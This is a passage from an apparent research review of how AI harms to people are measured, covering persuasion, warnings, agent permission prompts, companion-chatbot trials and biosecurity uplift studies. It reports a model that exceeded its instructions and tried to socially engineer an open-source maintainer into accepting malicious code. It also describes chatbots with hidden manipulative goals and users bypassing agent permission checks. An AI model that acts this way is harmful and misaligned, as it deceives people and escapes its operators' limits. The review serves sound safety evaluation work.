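Kalla's result depends heavily on the need for a policy to come up in conversation. That limit doesn't apply when someone asks a chatbot which fund to buy, because the user has raised the topic and is already paying attention. The laboratory results on investment choices may therefore be closer to ordinary use than those on politics. A single successful scam can also do serious harm, whereas a political campaign needs to persuade thousands of people.

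People pay a different kind of attention to companion chatbots, since they return for the conversation itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used a 28-day randomised trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day. It reports that AI emotional support shifts people's preferences even when they haven't chosen it. Because the researchers decided how often people talked, this trial can't show how often such shifts happen in normal use either.

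Inside an organisation, a manipulator may need to convince only one person, and reading the message may be part of that person's job. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes an example from its own testing. A model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, using social engineering (deception to get past security). The institute notes that such cases don't show how effective AI influence is. But an average shift in attitude across thousands of chatbot users would be the wrong measure of this risk, because one maintainer's decision can affect everyone who installs the software.

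A laboratory experiment estimates how much a model can persuade someone who is paying attention. This is the relevant measure for scams and for people who ask for advice. A field experiment estimates how much a particular product changes people's views in normal use, including when the topic never arises. The field estimate can go out of date even if the model stays the same. If the developer lets the chatbot start conversations or put paid promotions in its replies, users will encounter persuasion more often, and the developer would need to repeat the field experiment.

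## Do people notice, understand and act on warnings?

Warnings are an attractive remedy for over-reliance or manipulation because a developer can add them without changing anything else about the model. They are also easy to test automatically if the test only counts them. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to 17 models, three times each, and searched the replies for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count advice to see a doctor.

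Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of replies from models released in 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 figure is an average of four, two of which never gave a disclaimer. The researchers queried the models directly rather than through the consumer apps, so they would have missed any standing notice shown there. The decline is still too steep and steady for the choice of models to explain it. The researchers report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%, but this is hard to reconcile with their own data, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its replies about chest X-rays.

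Sharma and colleagues consider the decline in disclaimers dangerous and want one in every medical reply. Their count can't show that the old disclaimers protected anybody or that the proposed ones would, because no patients took part. It would include a reply that said "I am an AI" and then gave a fatal dose, but not one that only told the user to go to hospital immediately.

### From seeing a warning to acting on it

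Psychologists had studied warnings on ladders, medicines and pesticides for decades before chatbots existed. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reviews this work and describes the communication-human information processing model, in which a source sends a warning through a channel to a person, who processes it in stages. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter) describes a later version that divides attention into turning to the warning and staying with it long enough to take it in. If processing fails at any stage, the warning may never affect what the person does.

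In a hypothetical example, a chatbot tells a parent how much medicine to give a feverish child and adds, "AI can hallucinate. Check doses with a pharmacist."

| Stage | What the parent has to do | How the warning could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Notice the warning and read it | The parent finds the number and stops reading |
| Comprehension | Understand the danger | The parent doesn't know that "hallucinate" means the dose could be made up |
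| Belief | Accept that the danger is real | The last fifty answers were fine, so the parent takes the line for legal boilerplate |
| Motivation | Decide that checking is worth the trouble | It's midnight and the child is crying |
| Behaviour | Check the dose | The parent rings the pharmacy, which is closed |

The losses at each stage compound. If 80% of parents got through each of the five stages, only about 33% (0.8⁵) would end up checking the dose. Making the warning impossible to miss would raise that to about 41% (0.8⁴), so a more prominent warning can help less than expected. This calculation treats the stages as independent, which they aren't really, since someone who thinks a warning is boilerplate will also stop looking at it.

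Each stage also needs its own measure. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 98% of people noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were working with, which supports putting warnings close to the hazard. For comprehension, they cite standards that require 67% (international) or 85% (US) of the public to understand a warning symbol. A developer could test a disclaimer in the same way by showing it to a hundred people and asking what it means. Neither measure would show whether people acted on the warning, for example by calling a pharmacist.

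### Browser warnings in the laboratory and in ordinary use

Web browsers show full-page warnings before opening sites that may be dangerous. Some warn of malware or of phishing, in which a fake site collects passwords. Others, called SSL warnings, appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity. That can mean an attacker is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has set up the server badly.

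*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews earlier laboratory studies, which found that people often ignored browser warnings. In 2006, Dhamija and colleagues found that 15 of 22 people clicked through an SSL warning without reading it. Only one person could later recall what it said. Sunshine and colleagues surveyed 409 people in 2009, and fewer than half said they would continue past such a warning. But when the same team tested 100 people in a laboratory, between 55% and 90% continued to their bank's website, depending on the browser.

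Akhawe and Felt then studied 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed during ordinary use in May and June 2013. People clicked through 33.0% of Firefox's SSL warnings, compared with 55% to 80% in laboratory studies of slightly older versions. For malware and phishing warnings, the rates ranged from 9% to 23%. The laboratory studies probably made people look more careless than they were. In one replication, over 40% of participants said the setting influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another experiment, 53% of participants clicked through overall, but only 36% of those using their own bank passwords did.

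In the field, users clicked through Chrome's SSL warning 70.2% of the time, a much higher rate than for Firefox's. Continuing took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox. Chrome also repeated the warning on every visit, while Firefox by default stopped warning about a site once the user had accepted it. Users were not randomly assigned to browsers, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap. But Google later ran a field experiment on a redesigned warning whose visual cues favoured the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points.

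The field data measure only the last stage of Wogalter's model. Someone who clicks through a warning may have ignored it or may know that their employer's server has an expired certificate. A fifth of the Firefox users who continued past an SSL warning also unticked a default option, so at least some of them were thinking about what they were doing. Researchers would have to ask or watch the rest to find out what they were thinking.

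### Habituation and agents' permission requests

Akhawe and Felt also found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. This loss of attention to a repeated warning is called habituation, and it can happen even if every warning is accurate. People also learn, reasonably, to ignore warnings that keep turning out to be false. These two effects are hard to tell apart in field data because the most frequent warnings are often the least accurate.

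AI agents that run commands on a user's computer can produce many warnings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a figure of 97%.

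A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If only 1 request in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything in other settings. To judge whether users are careless, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous, just as they need to know which advice was wrong to measure over-reliance.

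Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks, and at one point in each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic also tested an automated classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 89%.

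The drop from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, although testers who reached fifty requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The browser studies give reason to doubt that real users are as careless as these testers, who worked in a practice environment and had no files of their own to lose. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. But even if people protecting their own files were three times as vigilant, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

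Many users have also turned off some of the warnings. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests bypassed. In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default on several of its plans. Claude now asks the user mainly when the classifier has blocked it and it can't find a safer route. This should reduce habituation because people see far fewer requests, but nobody reviews a dangerous command the classifier lets through. Human review would have added little in the experiment, where testers had refused only 6 of the 116 planted commands that the classifier allowed.

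### Disclaimers and labels in a conversation

Habituation is a problem for the proposal to put a disclaimer on every medical reply. The disclaimer also wouldn't help readers tell good replies from bad ones, any more than randomly placed hedges would. Experiments on reliance have had mixed results. Bo and colleagues' standing disclaimer helped on only one of two tasks. Liao and Sundar's warning icon had no effect, though people who clicked a button to verify false claims found them less credible. That fits older research on physical products by Wogalter and colleagues, who report that people are more likely to notice, remember and obey a warning if they have to handle it to use the product. Both reliance experiments tested warnings that were new to the participants, so neither shows what effect a disclaimer would have after people had seen it hundreds of times.

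Sharma and colleagues' count also included reminders that the chatbot isn't human, such as "I am an AI". These could conceivably backfire when the subject is factual. People in Jones's and Maier's experiments already favoured AI advisers over human ones. If that is partly because they think computers are knowledgeable and impartial, a reminder would reinforce the preference. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a chatbot with or without the reminder and compare what they did. Asking them afterwards whether they knew it was a machine would only test comprehension.

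More specific warnings may work better. In the October 2026 experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. On-screen notices cut the shift in belief from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a 100-point scale. After the chatbot's third reply, people in the group with notices had to read one saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. People could click to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its motive.

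The 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the effect is clearly real. The notices changed what people thought of the chatbot more than what they meant to do. They lowered trust in its intentions by 0.84 standard deviations and the intention to act on its advice by 0.52. People who had the notices challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages and simply carried on with the conversation in 40.5%.

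The experiment can't show what happens when a label is wrong. The researchers had the chatbot choose its tactic before writing each reply and took the labels from that plan, so the labels didn't depend on detecting manipulation from the text. When the researchers tried to detect it from the text, their classifier failed. Its agreement with each of two researchers was close to chance (kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and those two researchers agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49).

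Even a much better classifier could produce mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 1% of conversations are manipulative, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest ones. In 10,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 15% of its warnings would be right. The other 85% might discourage people from following good advice, or lead them to ignore the warnings altogether.

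No one talked to an honest chatbot, so the experiment didn't measure how much good advice people would have rejected. Anything that made them more suspicious would have counted as a success. The researchers also tested all the parts of the interface together, so the opening notice alone might have caused much of the effect. A useful follow-up would include an honest chatbot and put unwarranted labels on some of its replies.

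Long-term use is just as uncertain, because each person had only one conversation of seven to ten messages. While designing the interface, the researchers interviewed 12 people. Some thought repeated warnings could become a burden, and most ignored a panel that listed every tactic so far. The researchers removed the panel and made everything after the first notice optional. That was probably sensible, but we still don't know whether anyone would read the tags after a month.

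### Colour-coded alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested warnings on clinicians during their ordinary work. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool in which GPT-4o checks the clinician's notes during a visit. A green tick means it found no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician may open. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can overrule.

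Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics between January and April 2025, in a study covering 106 clinicians and almost 40,000 visits. For the other clinicians, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. This let Korom and colleagues compare the two groups by the share of visits "left in red", meaning at least one part of the notes was still rated red at its final check.

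At first, that share was 35% to 40% in both groups. Clinicians were dismissing the pop-ups, often without changing anything, although Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good. Scoring only the quality of the alerts would not have revealed this problem.

Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that the tool slowed down when many people used it at once, which testing before the launch hadn't revealed. Some clinicians also wrote up their notes late, so an alert about a prescription could arrive after the patient had gone to collect it. Those clinicians might have noticed, understood and believed the alert but still found it awkward to act on. Earlier testing had found that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another, and that incomplete patient histories triggered so many red alerts that Penda had to relax the threshold.

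Penda cut the tool's average response time to below three seconds and, in March, began a campaign to promote its use. Respected colleagues explained the tool and coached others. Managers told clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers' and praised those who used the tool well. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check also fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but did not fall in the other group. Clinicians may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or they may have learned to write notes that avoided red alerts.

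A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table shows how many fewer errors they found in the group that had the tool, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | First month | After the campaign began |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% fewer (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% fewer (6.8% to 18.3%) |

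The intervals overlap, and Penda sped up the tool shortly before it started the coaching, so we can't tell from the table how much the coaching contributed. The later results are good evidence that the tool and the campaign together improved the notes. It is less clear whether patients benefited. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and most patients didn't respond. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

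The colours were informative but far from reliable. The doctors found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits where the final treatment check was red and in 33.6% of those where it was green.

A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patients' health directly. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. This occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial found no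 clear effect in either direction.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought that 71.6% of these decisions were not clinically justified. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so clinicians' incomplete response may partly explain why the tool had no detectable effect on patients. Another possible reason is that some clinicians in the control group kept habits they had learned from AI Consult. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so they had probably used the tool for months.

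The trial was also designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect to expect from a pop-up. Notes did improve again, with the odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest change in rare events such as hospitalisation or death would take more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her catch a baby's heart defect, which she says she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the defect. Such a trial could miss a case like this because, if she had sent the baby home, nothing might have gone visibly wrong within 14 days.

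## What do weeks or months of use show that one session cannot?

Some of the harms people worry about with chatbots develop only with repeated use. Someone might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, see less of other people, or lose a skill they no longer practise. Tests that score single replies miss these harms. If someone asks a chatbot every day for a year to draft a tactful message to their sister, they may get worse at talking to her, but the last draft will look as harmless as the first. Longer transcripts help only if the harm shows up in the text, and someone who skips a party to chat may never mention the party.

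To detect these harms, researchers have to measure the same people more than once. They also need a comparison group, because other events during the month could cause the same changes. Loss of skill is the least studied of these harms. To measure it, researchers would have to test how well people perform without the chatbot, both before and after months of use, and none of the long studies described here did that.

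### How researchers run a diary study

Researchers planning a diary study must first decide what should trigger an entry. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a two-week study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, each such conversation triggered an entry. Within a few hours, participants filled in a 12-question form that covered why they had started the conversation and how far they trusted the chatbot, and they could attach the transcript. The participant decides which conversations qualify, though, and someone who asks for help with an angry email may not think of it as emotional support.

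Other studies ask for entries at a fixed time. *Reimagining Personal Data* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, sent participants a reminder at 9 pm every day. This produces entries even for uneventful days, but people may only vaguely remember a conversation from that morning. Experience sampling prompts people, often several times a day, to report how they feel or whom they are with. They have little to remember, but they are interrupted a lot. Researchers can also combine triggers. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind people spent ten days using an assistant that answers questions about images. They made an entry for each interaction and answered a few more questions each evening.

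Interviews usually follow, and the entries give the interviewer specific things to ask about. If an entry reads "asked about chest pain, felt calmer", the interviewer can find out whether the person felt calmer because they now thought the pain was probably harmless or because they felt listened to.

Diaries still depend on memory. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) asked young adults in relationships with AI companions to write about key moments, such as how the relationship began. It chose these over daily entries because a key moment could have come at any point, and at least one relationship had lasted more than a year. This captures turning points that a one-week diary would miss, but someone whose relationship has ended may remember its beginning differently. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), from the same project, let people who were still dating their companion add screenshots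 of that week's conversations, which depend less on memory.

People also drop out, and more do so the longer a study lasts. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* describes a 12-month survey in which 979 of 2,149 people completed all four rounds. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links companionship use on Character.AI to lower well-being about a year later, but only 439 of its 1,182 participants came back. The researchers adjusted for this dropout statistically, but if the people who were doing worst were also the least likely to answer, the true link could be stronger than the reported one.

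Taking part in a study can also change what people do. The diary study in *Say It My Way* asked for at least 25 interactions, so it can't show how often participants would normally have used the assistant. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) began by telling patients that chatbots were no replacement for professional care. The warning was right, but it may have made these patients more cautious than others.

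Diaries can record what people do with a chatbot's answers after the chat ends. In Cao and colleagues' four-week study, 25 patients kept diaries about using chatbots for their own health problems. They used chatbots to make sense of medical jargon and for emotional support, and they took the answers to their doctors and used them to negotiate decisions. A chat log would not include those negotiations. Twenty-five people are too few to show how common this is, but a developer who read the study would know to ask about it in a larger one.

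### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues report a 28-day trial in which people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI recruited 2,539 people, and 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything they liked).

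Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence on the chatbot (including distress at being separated from it) and problematic use (compulsive use that does harm).

The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. The first version, from March 2025, reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting.

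The comparison in the first version was unreliable because which ChatGPT people were given affected how long they chatted. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and people with the engaging voice averaged 6.16. Someone who chatted for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users but typical of people with the engaging voice. Comparing people with equal usage means comparing different sorts of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

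The trial's other findings don't come from random assignment at all.

| Finding | Who was compared | Can it show that the chatbot was the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither voice nor topic made a significant difference to the four outcomes | Randomly assigned groups | Yes, but the trial found no effect |
| People became slightly less lonely and also socialised less over the four weeks | The same people before and after | No, because every group used a chatbot and the season or holidays could explain it |
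| People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, with more problematic use | People who chose to use it more and people who chose to use it less | No, because the two groups may have differed in other ways |

The last finding is the most likely to worry people. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, so the result isn't simply due to already lonely people chatting more. But someone whose relationship broke down in the second week could easily have become lonelier and also started chatting more. OpenAI says in its own summary that these correlations are not causal.

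The "heavy use" in the trial was also fairly light. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely over the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. Emotional dependence after the first week averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. So the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a chatbot, and it could have missed a serious effect on a few participants.

OpenAI looked for such people on its own platform. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as distress, pet names or seeking support. They compared ordinary users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

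Even among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The signs the classifiers detect were concentrated in the top tenth of these users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide these few people. The researchers also followed power users for up to three months. The rate of emotional language stayed flat or fell for most of them but rose steadily for a minority.

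Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model or something in these people's lives had caused the rise. They also sent users a short survey and got 4,076 replies. People who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers measure something real. However, only around 400 respondents had enough conversations in English to be included in that comparison.

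### Companionship and advice

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford that varied the chatbot's behaviour much more precisely. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of the open model Llama 3.1 to make five versions, which ranged from acting cold and formal to acting very keen to form a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

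A one-session test would have overstated the appeal of the relationship-seeking versions and missed some of their effects on users. After the first conversation, people rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people got bored with the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the others. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness at the end of conversations, by about 6 points on average, and their sadness grew faster over the month. They also became keener to seek out AI companionship in future, an effect that Kirk and colleagues did not find in people who had only one conversation.

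For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while liking fell, a pattern Kirk and colleagues compare to the early stages of dependence. It was about 4 percentage points more common with the warm versions than with the cold ones, and about 9 points more common when people also talked about emotional subjects instead of politics. The comparison with addiction calls for caution because most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access, and may have been ordinary sadness about an ending rather than a disorder.

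The researchers tried to check these self-reports by observing behaviour. At the end of the study, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% of those who had used it repeatedly did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of the group that had met the chatbot once, which implies that about 28% of that group did. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

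After a month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health (with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations), loneliness or social connection. So the trial found more attachment, but no benefit and no general harm. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version, and the most extreme version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway in warmth from neutral to the version that produced the most attachment.

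The institute's other long experiment used one conversation and a later follow-up, so it can show what people did with the AI's advice but not the effect of repeated conversations. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The well-being of those who had discussed a problem was no better than the control group's.

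This chatbot would have scored almost perfectly on a safety test of its transcripts, since only 0.09% of the messages it generated were potentially harmful. The researchers filtered those out before anyone saw them. People said they followed the chatbot's advice, but it didn't make them feel any better than a chat about hobbies did. The 75.6% figure for following the advice is self-reported, though, and some people may have counted things they were going to do anyway.

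*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author from the institute, reports a trial of flattery with 1,364 US adults. The researchers assigned each person to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the affirming chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. They also became less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). They spent no less time with other people, so a study that only counted hours of socialising would have missed this difference.

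This is a small effect on a secondary measure, and I'd want to see it replicated before relying much on it. But in a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three chatbot styles chose to continue with the affirming one.

### Taking the chatbot away

All of these trials gave people a chatbot to use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Participants also answered short daily surveys about how many people they had dealt with and how long they had spent socialising and working, so the experiment was also a simple diary study.

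Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group, with a margin of error of about 0.09. People also reported seeing others in person more often, and this difference grew over the two weeks in the daily surveys. Their working time and mood didn't change detectably. Among those who answered a follow-up two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16.

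Few of these people were using ChatGPT for company, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to other people for something they would have asked an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. ChatGPT's logs would include a request for a recipe but wouldn't show that it had replaced a conversation with a relative.

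The effect is small, and participants knew what they were giving up, so some may have made a point of seeing friends or expected to feel less lonely. Dropout was also uneven, at 14% in the two-week group and 26% in the one-day group. Reweighting for dropout gave similar estimates, but it corrects only for differences the researchers had measured. About one in five of those who finished the two-week group had used AI when they weren't supposed to, which would tend to make the effect look smaller.

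The trial also gives a reason to doubt that heavy use caused the worse outcomes in Fang's trial. If more time with ChatGPT made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have gained the most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues did not find this. People with older accounts did benefit more from stopping. Neither result is conclusive, because people estimated their own usage and the study excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day.

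At the follow-up, the two-week group also felt more competent than the one-day group. This is the closest any of these trials came to measuring loss of skill, but people can feel competent without being able to write a report unaided.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. This is compatible with Zhao's result, because a trial of 183 people could easily miss an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, and three weeks with a new chatbot may have less effect than years of relying on one.

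### What conversation logs add

Detecting rare harms requires far more people than any of these trials had. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. The most common severe form, the potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

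Fang's trial had 31,857 conversations, so a rate of one in a thousand would mean about 32 of this kind. The Claude logs contained enough of them to sort into patterns. In one, Claude spent 50 to 100 or more exchanges writing romantic messages for people to send, including emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. In another, it confirmed people's beliefs that others were persecuting them.

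Sharma and colleagues could usually establish only "potential" because they couldn't see whether the person sent the message or believed the theory. For privacy reasons, they analysed one conversation at a time, so they also couldn't follow anyone from one week to the next. They know about some cases only because the user mentioned them in the chat. A few people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and the researchers quote the phrase "it wasn't me". This method would miss anyone who was just as unhappy but never told Claude, as well as anyone for whom the message worked well.

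The study's definition of disempowerment also mostly leaves out loss of skill. For example, it doesn't count someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That is reasonable for a study of whether people act on their own values, but a low rate of disempowerment is therefore little evidence of whether people are forgetting how to do things.

Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This fits the popularity of the affirming chatbot in Ibrahim's experiment, and it is a problem for developers who train models on users' immediate reactions. The share of rated conversations with such potential also seems to have risen between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because the models and the kind of people who send feedback may both have changed.

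A developer could learn more by asking a few hundred consenting users to keep a diary and matching the entries to their conversations. No developer appears to have published a diary study as part of a model's safety evaluation. The closest study is Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment in which 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days and filled in a survey after each session. The chatbot had access to earlier sessions or intake survey answers for some participants and had no personal information about the others.

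How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A test with one session per person would have missed this. But the researchers chose the topics and the timing, so the surveys don't show what people would have chosen to ask, or whether they would have used the chatbot at all.

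## How much does a model add to what a person could do without it?

Most of the experiments so far measured how using a model for ordinary purposes affects people. For catastrophic risks such as a biological attack, evaluators need to know whether a model lets someone do harm they couldn't have done otherwise. Uplift studies are controlled experiments that test this by comparing people who have a model with people who have only their usual tools, such as the internet. Several developers' safety frameworks define thresholds in terms of this kind of help to do harm, so uplift studies bear more directly on decisions about catastrophic misuse than other human-participant studies do.

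### What the control group is for

Suppose people with a model complete 40% of a set of tasks. That is alarming if people with a search engine complete 4%, and unremarkable if they complete 38%. Red teaming usually leaves this open, because it stops once the model has produced something harmful. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

Uplift = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

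The ratio is 10 in the first case and about 1.05 in the second.

The answer depends heavily on who takes part. If a model raises novices' success rate from 2% to 8% and experts' from 80% to 88%, the novices' rate is 4 times what it was and the experts' only 1.1 times, although the experts gained more percentage points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting separate figures for each level of expertise, and warns that a modest improvement could matter more for a well-equipped group than its ratio suggests. A large ratio can also accompany a low success rate, as in this example, where 92% of novices still fail with the model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study, instead considers uplift real when a novice becomes able to do a complex task competently.

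The measured benefit also depends on training and safeguards. Participants with an afternoon's practice may get less out of a model than someone who has used it for a year. Researchers who switch the safeguards off measure how much the model could help someone who gets past them, which may be more than the released product would. Results also vary for the same model. Vaccaro and colleagues list three Anthropic trials in which the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32. The task differed in at least one of them, and chance may explain some of the remaining variation.

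The control group also has to stay away from AI, which is difficult now that search engines show AI answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unauthorised use by the control group among the main threats to these trials, along with model updates partway through. If the control group uses a helpful model, uplift will look too small.

Some researchers compare two models instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a biosecurity trial in which Reflection compared a pre-release version of its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing model. The trial had 20 participants and found no significant difference. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but that doesn't follow, because two equally helpful models would also show no difference.

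Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense if the question is whether one more release adds risk, but small increases compound over several releases. If each of five successive models gives people 1.2 times the success rate of the one before, the fifth gives them about 2.5 times the original rate (1.2⁵), and a 20-person trial would probably be too small to detect any of the individual increases.

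### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats, an early example, had 100 participants, 25 in each condition, and found no significant uplift. Two studies published in February 2026 tested novices with models from 2025, and their results were very different.

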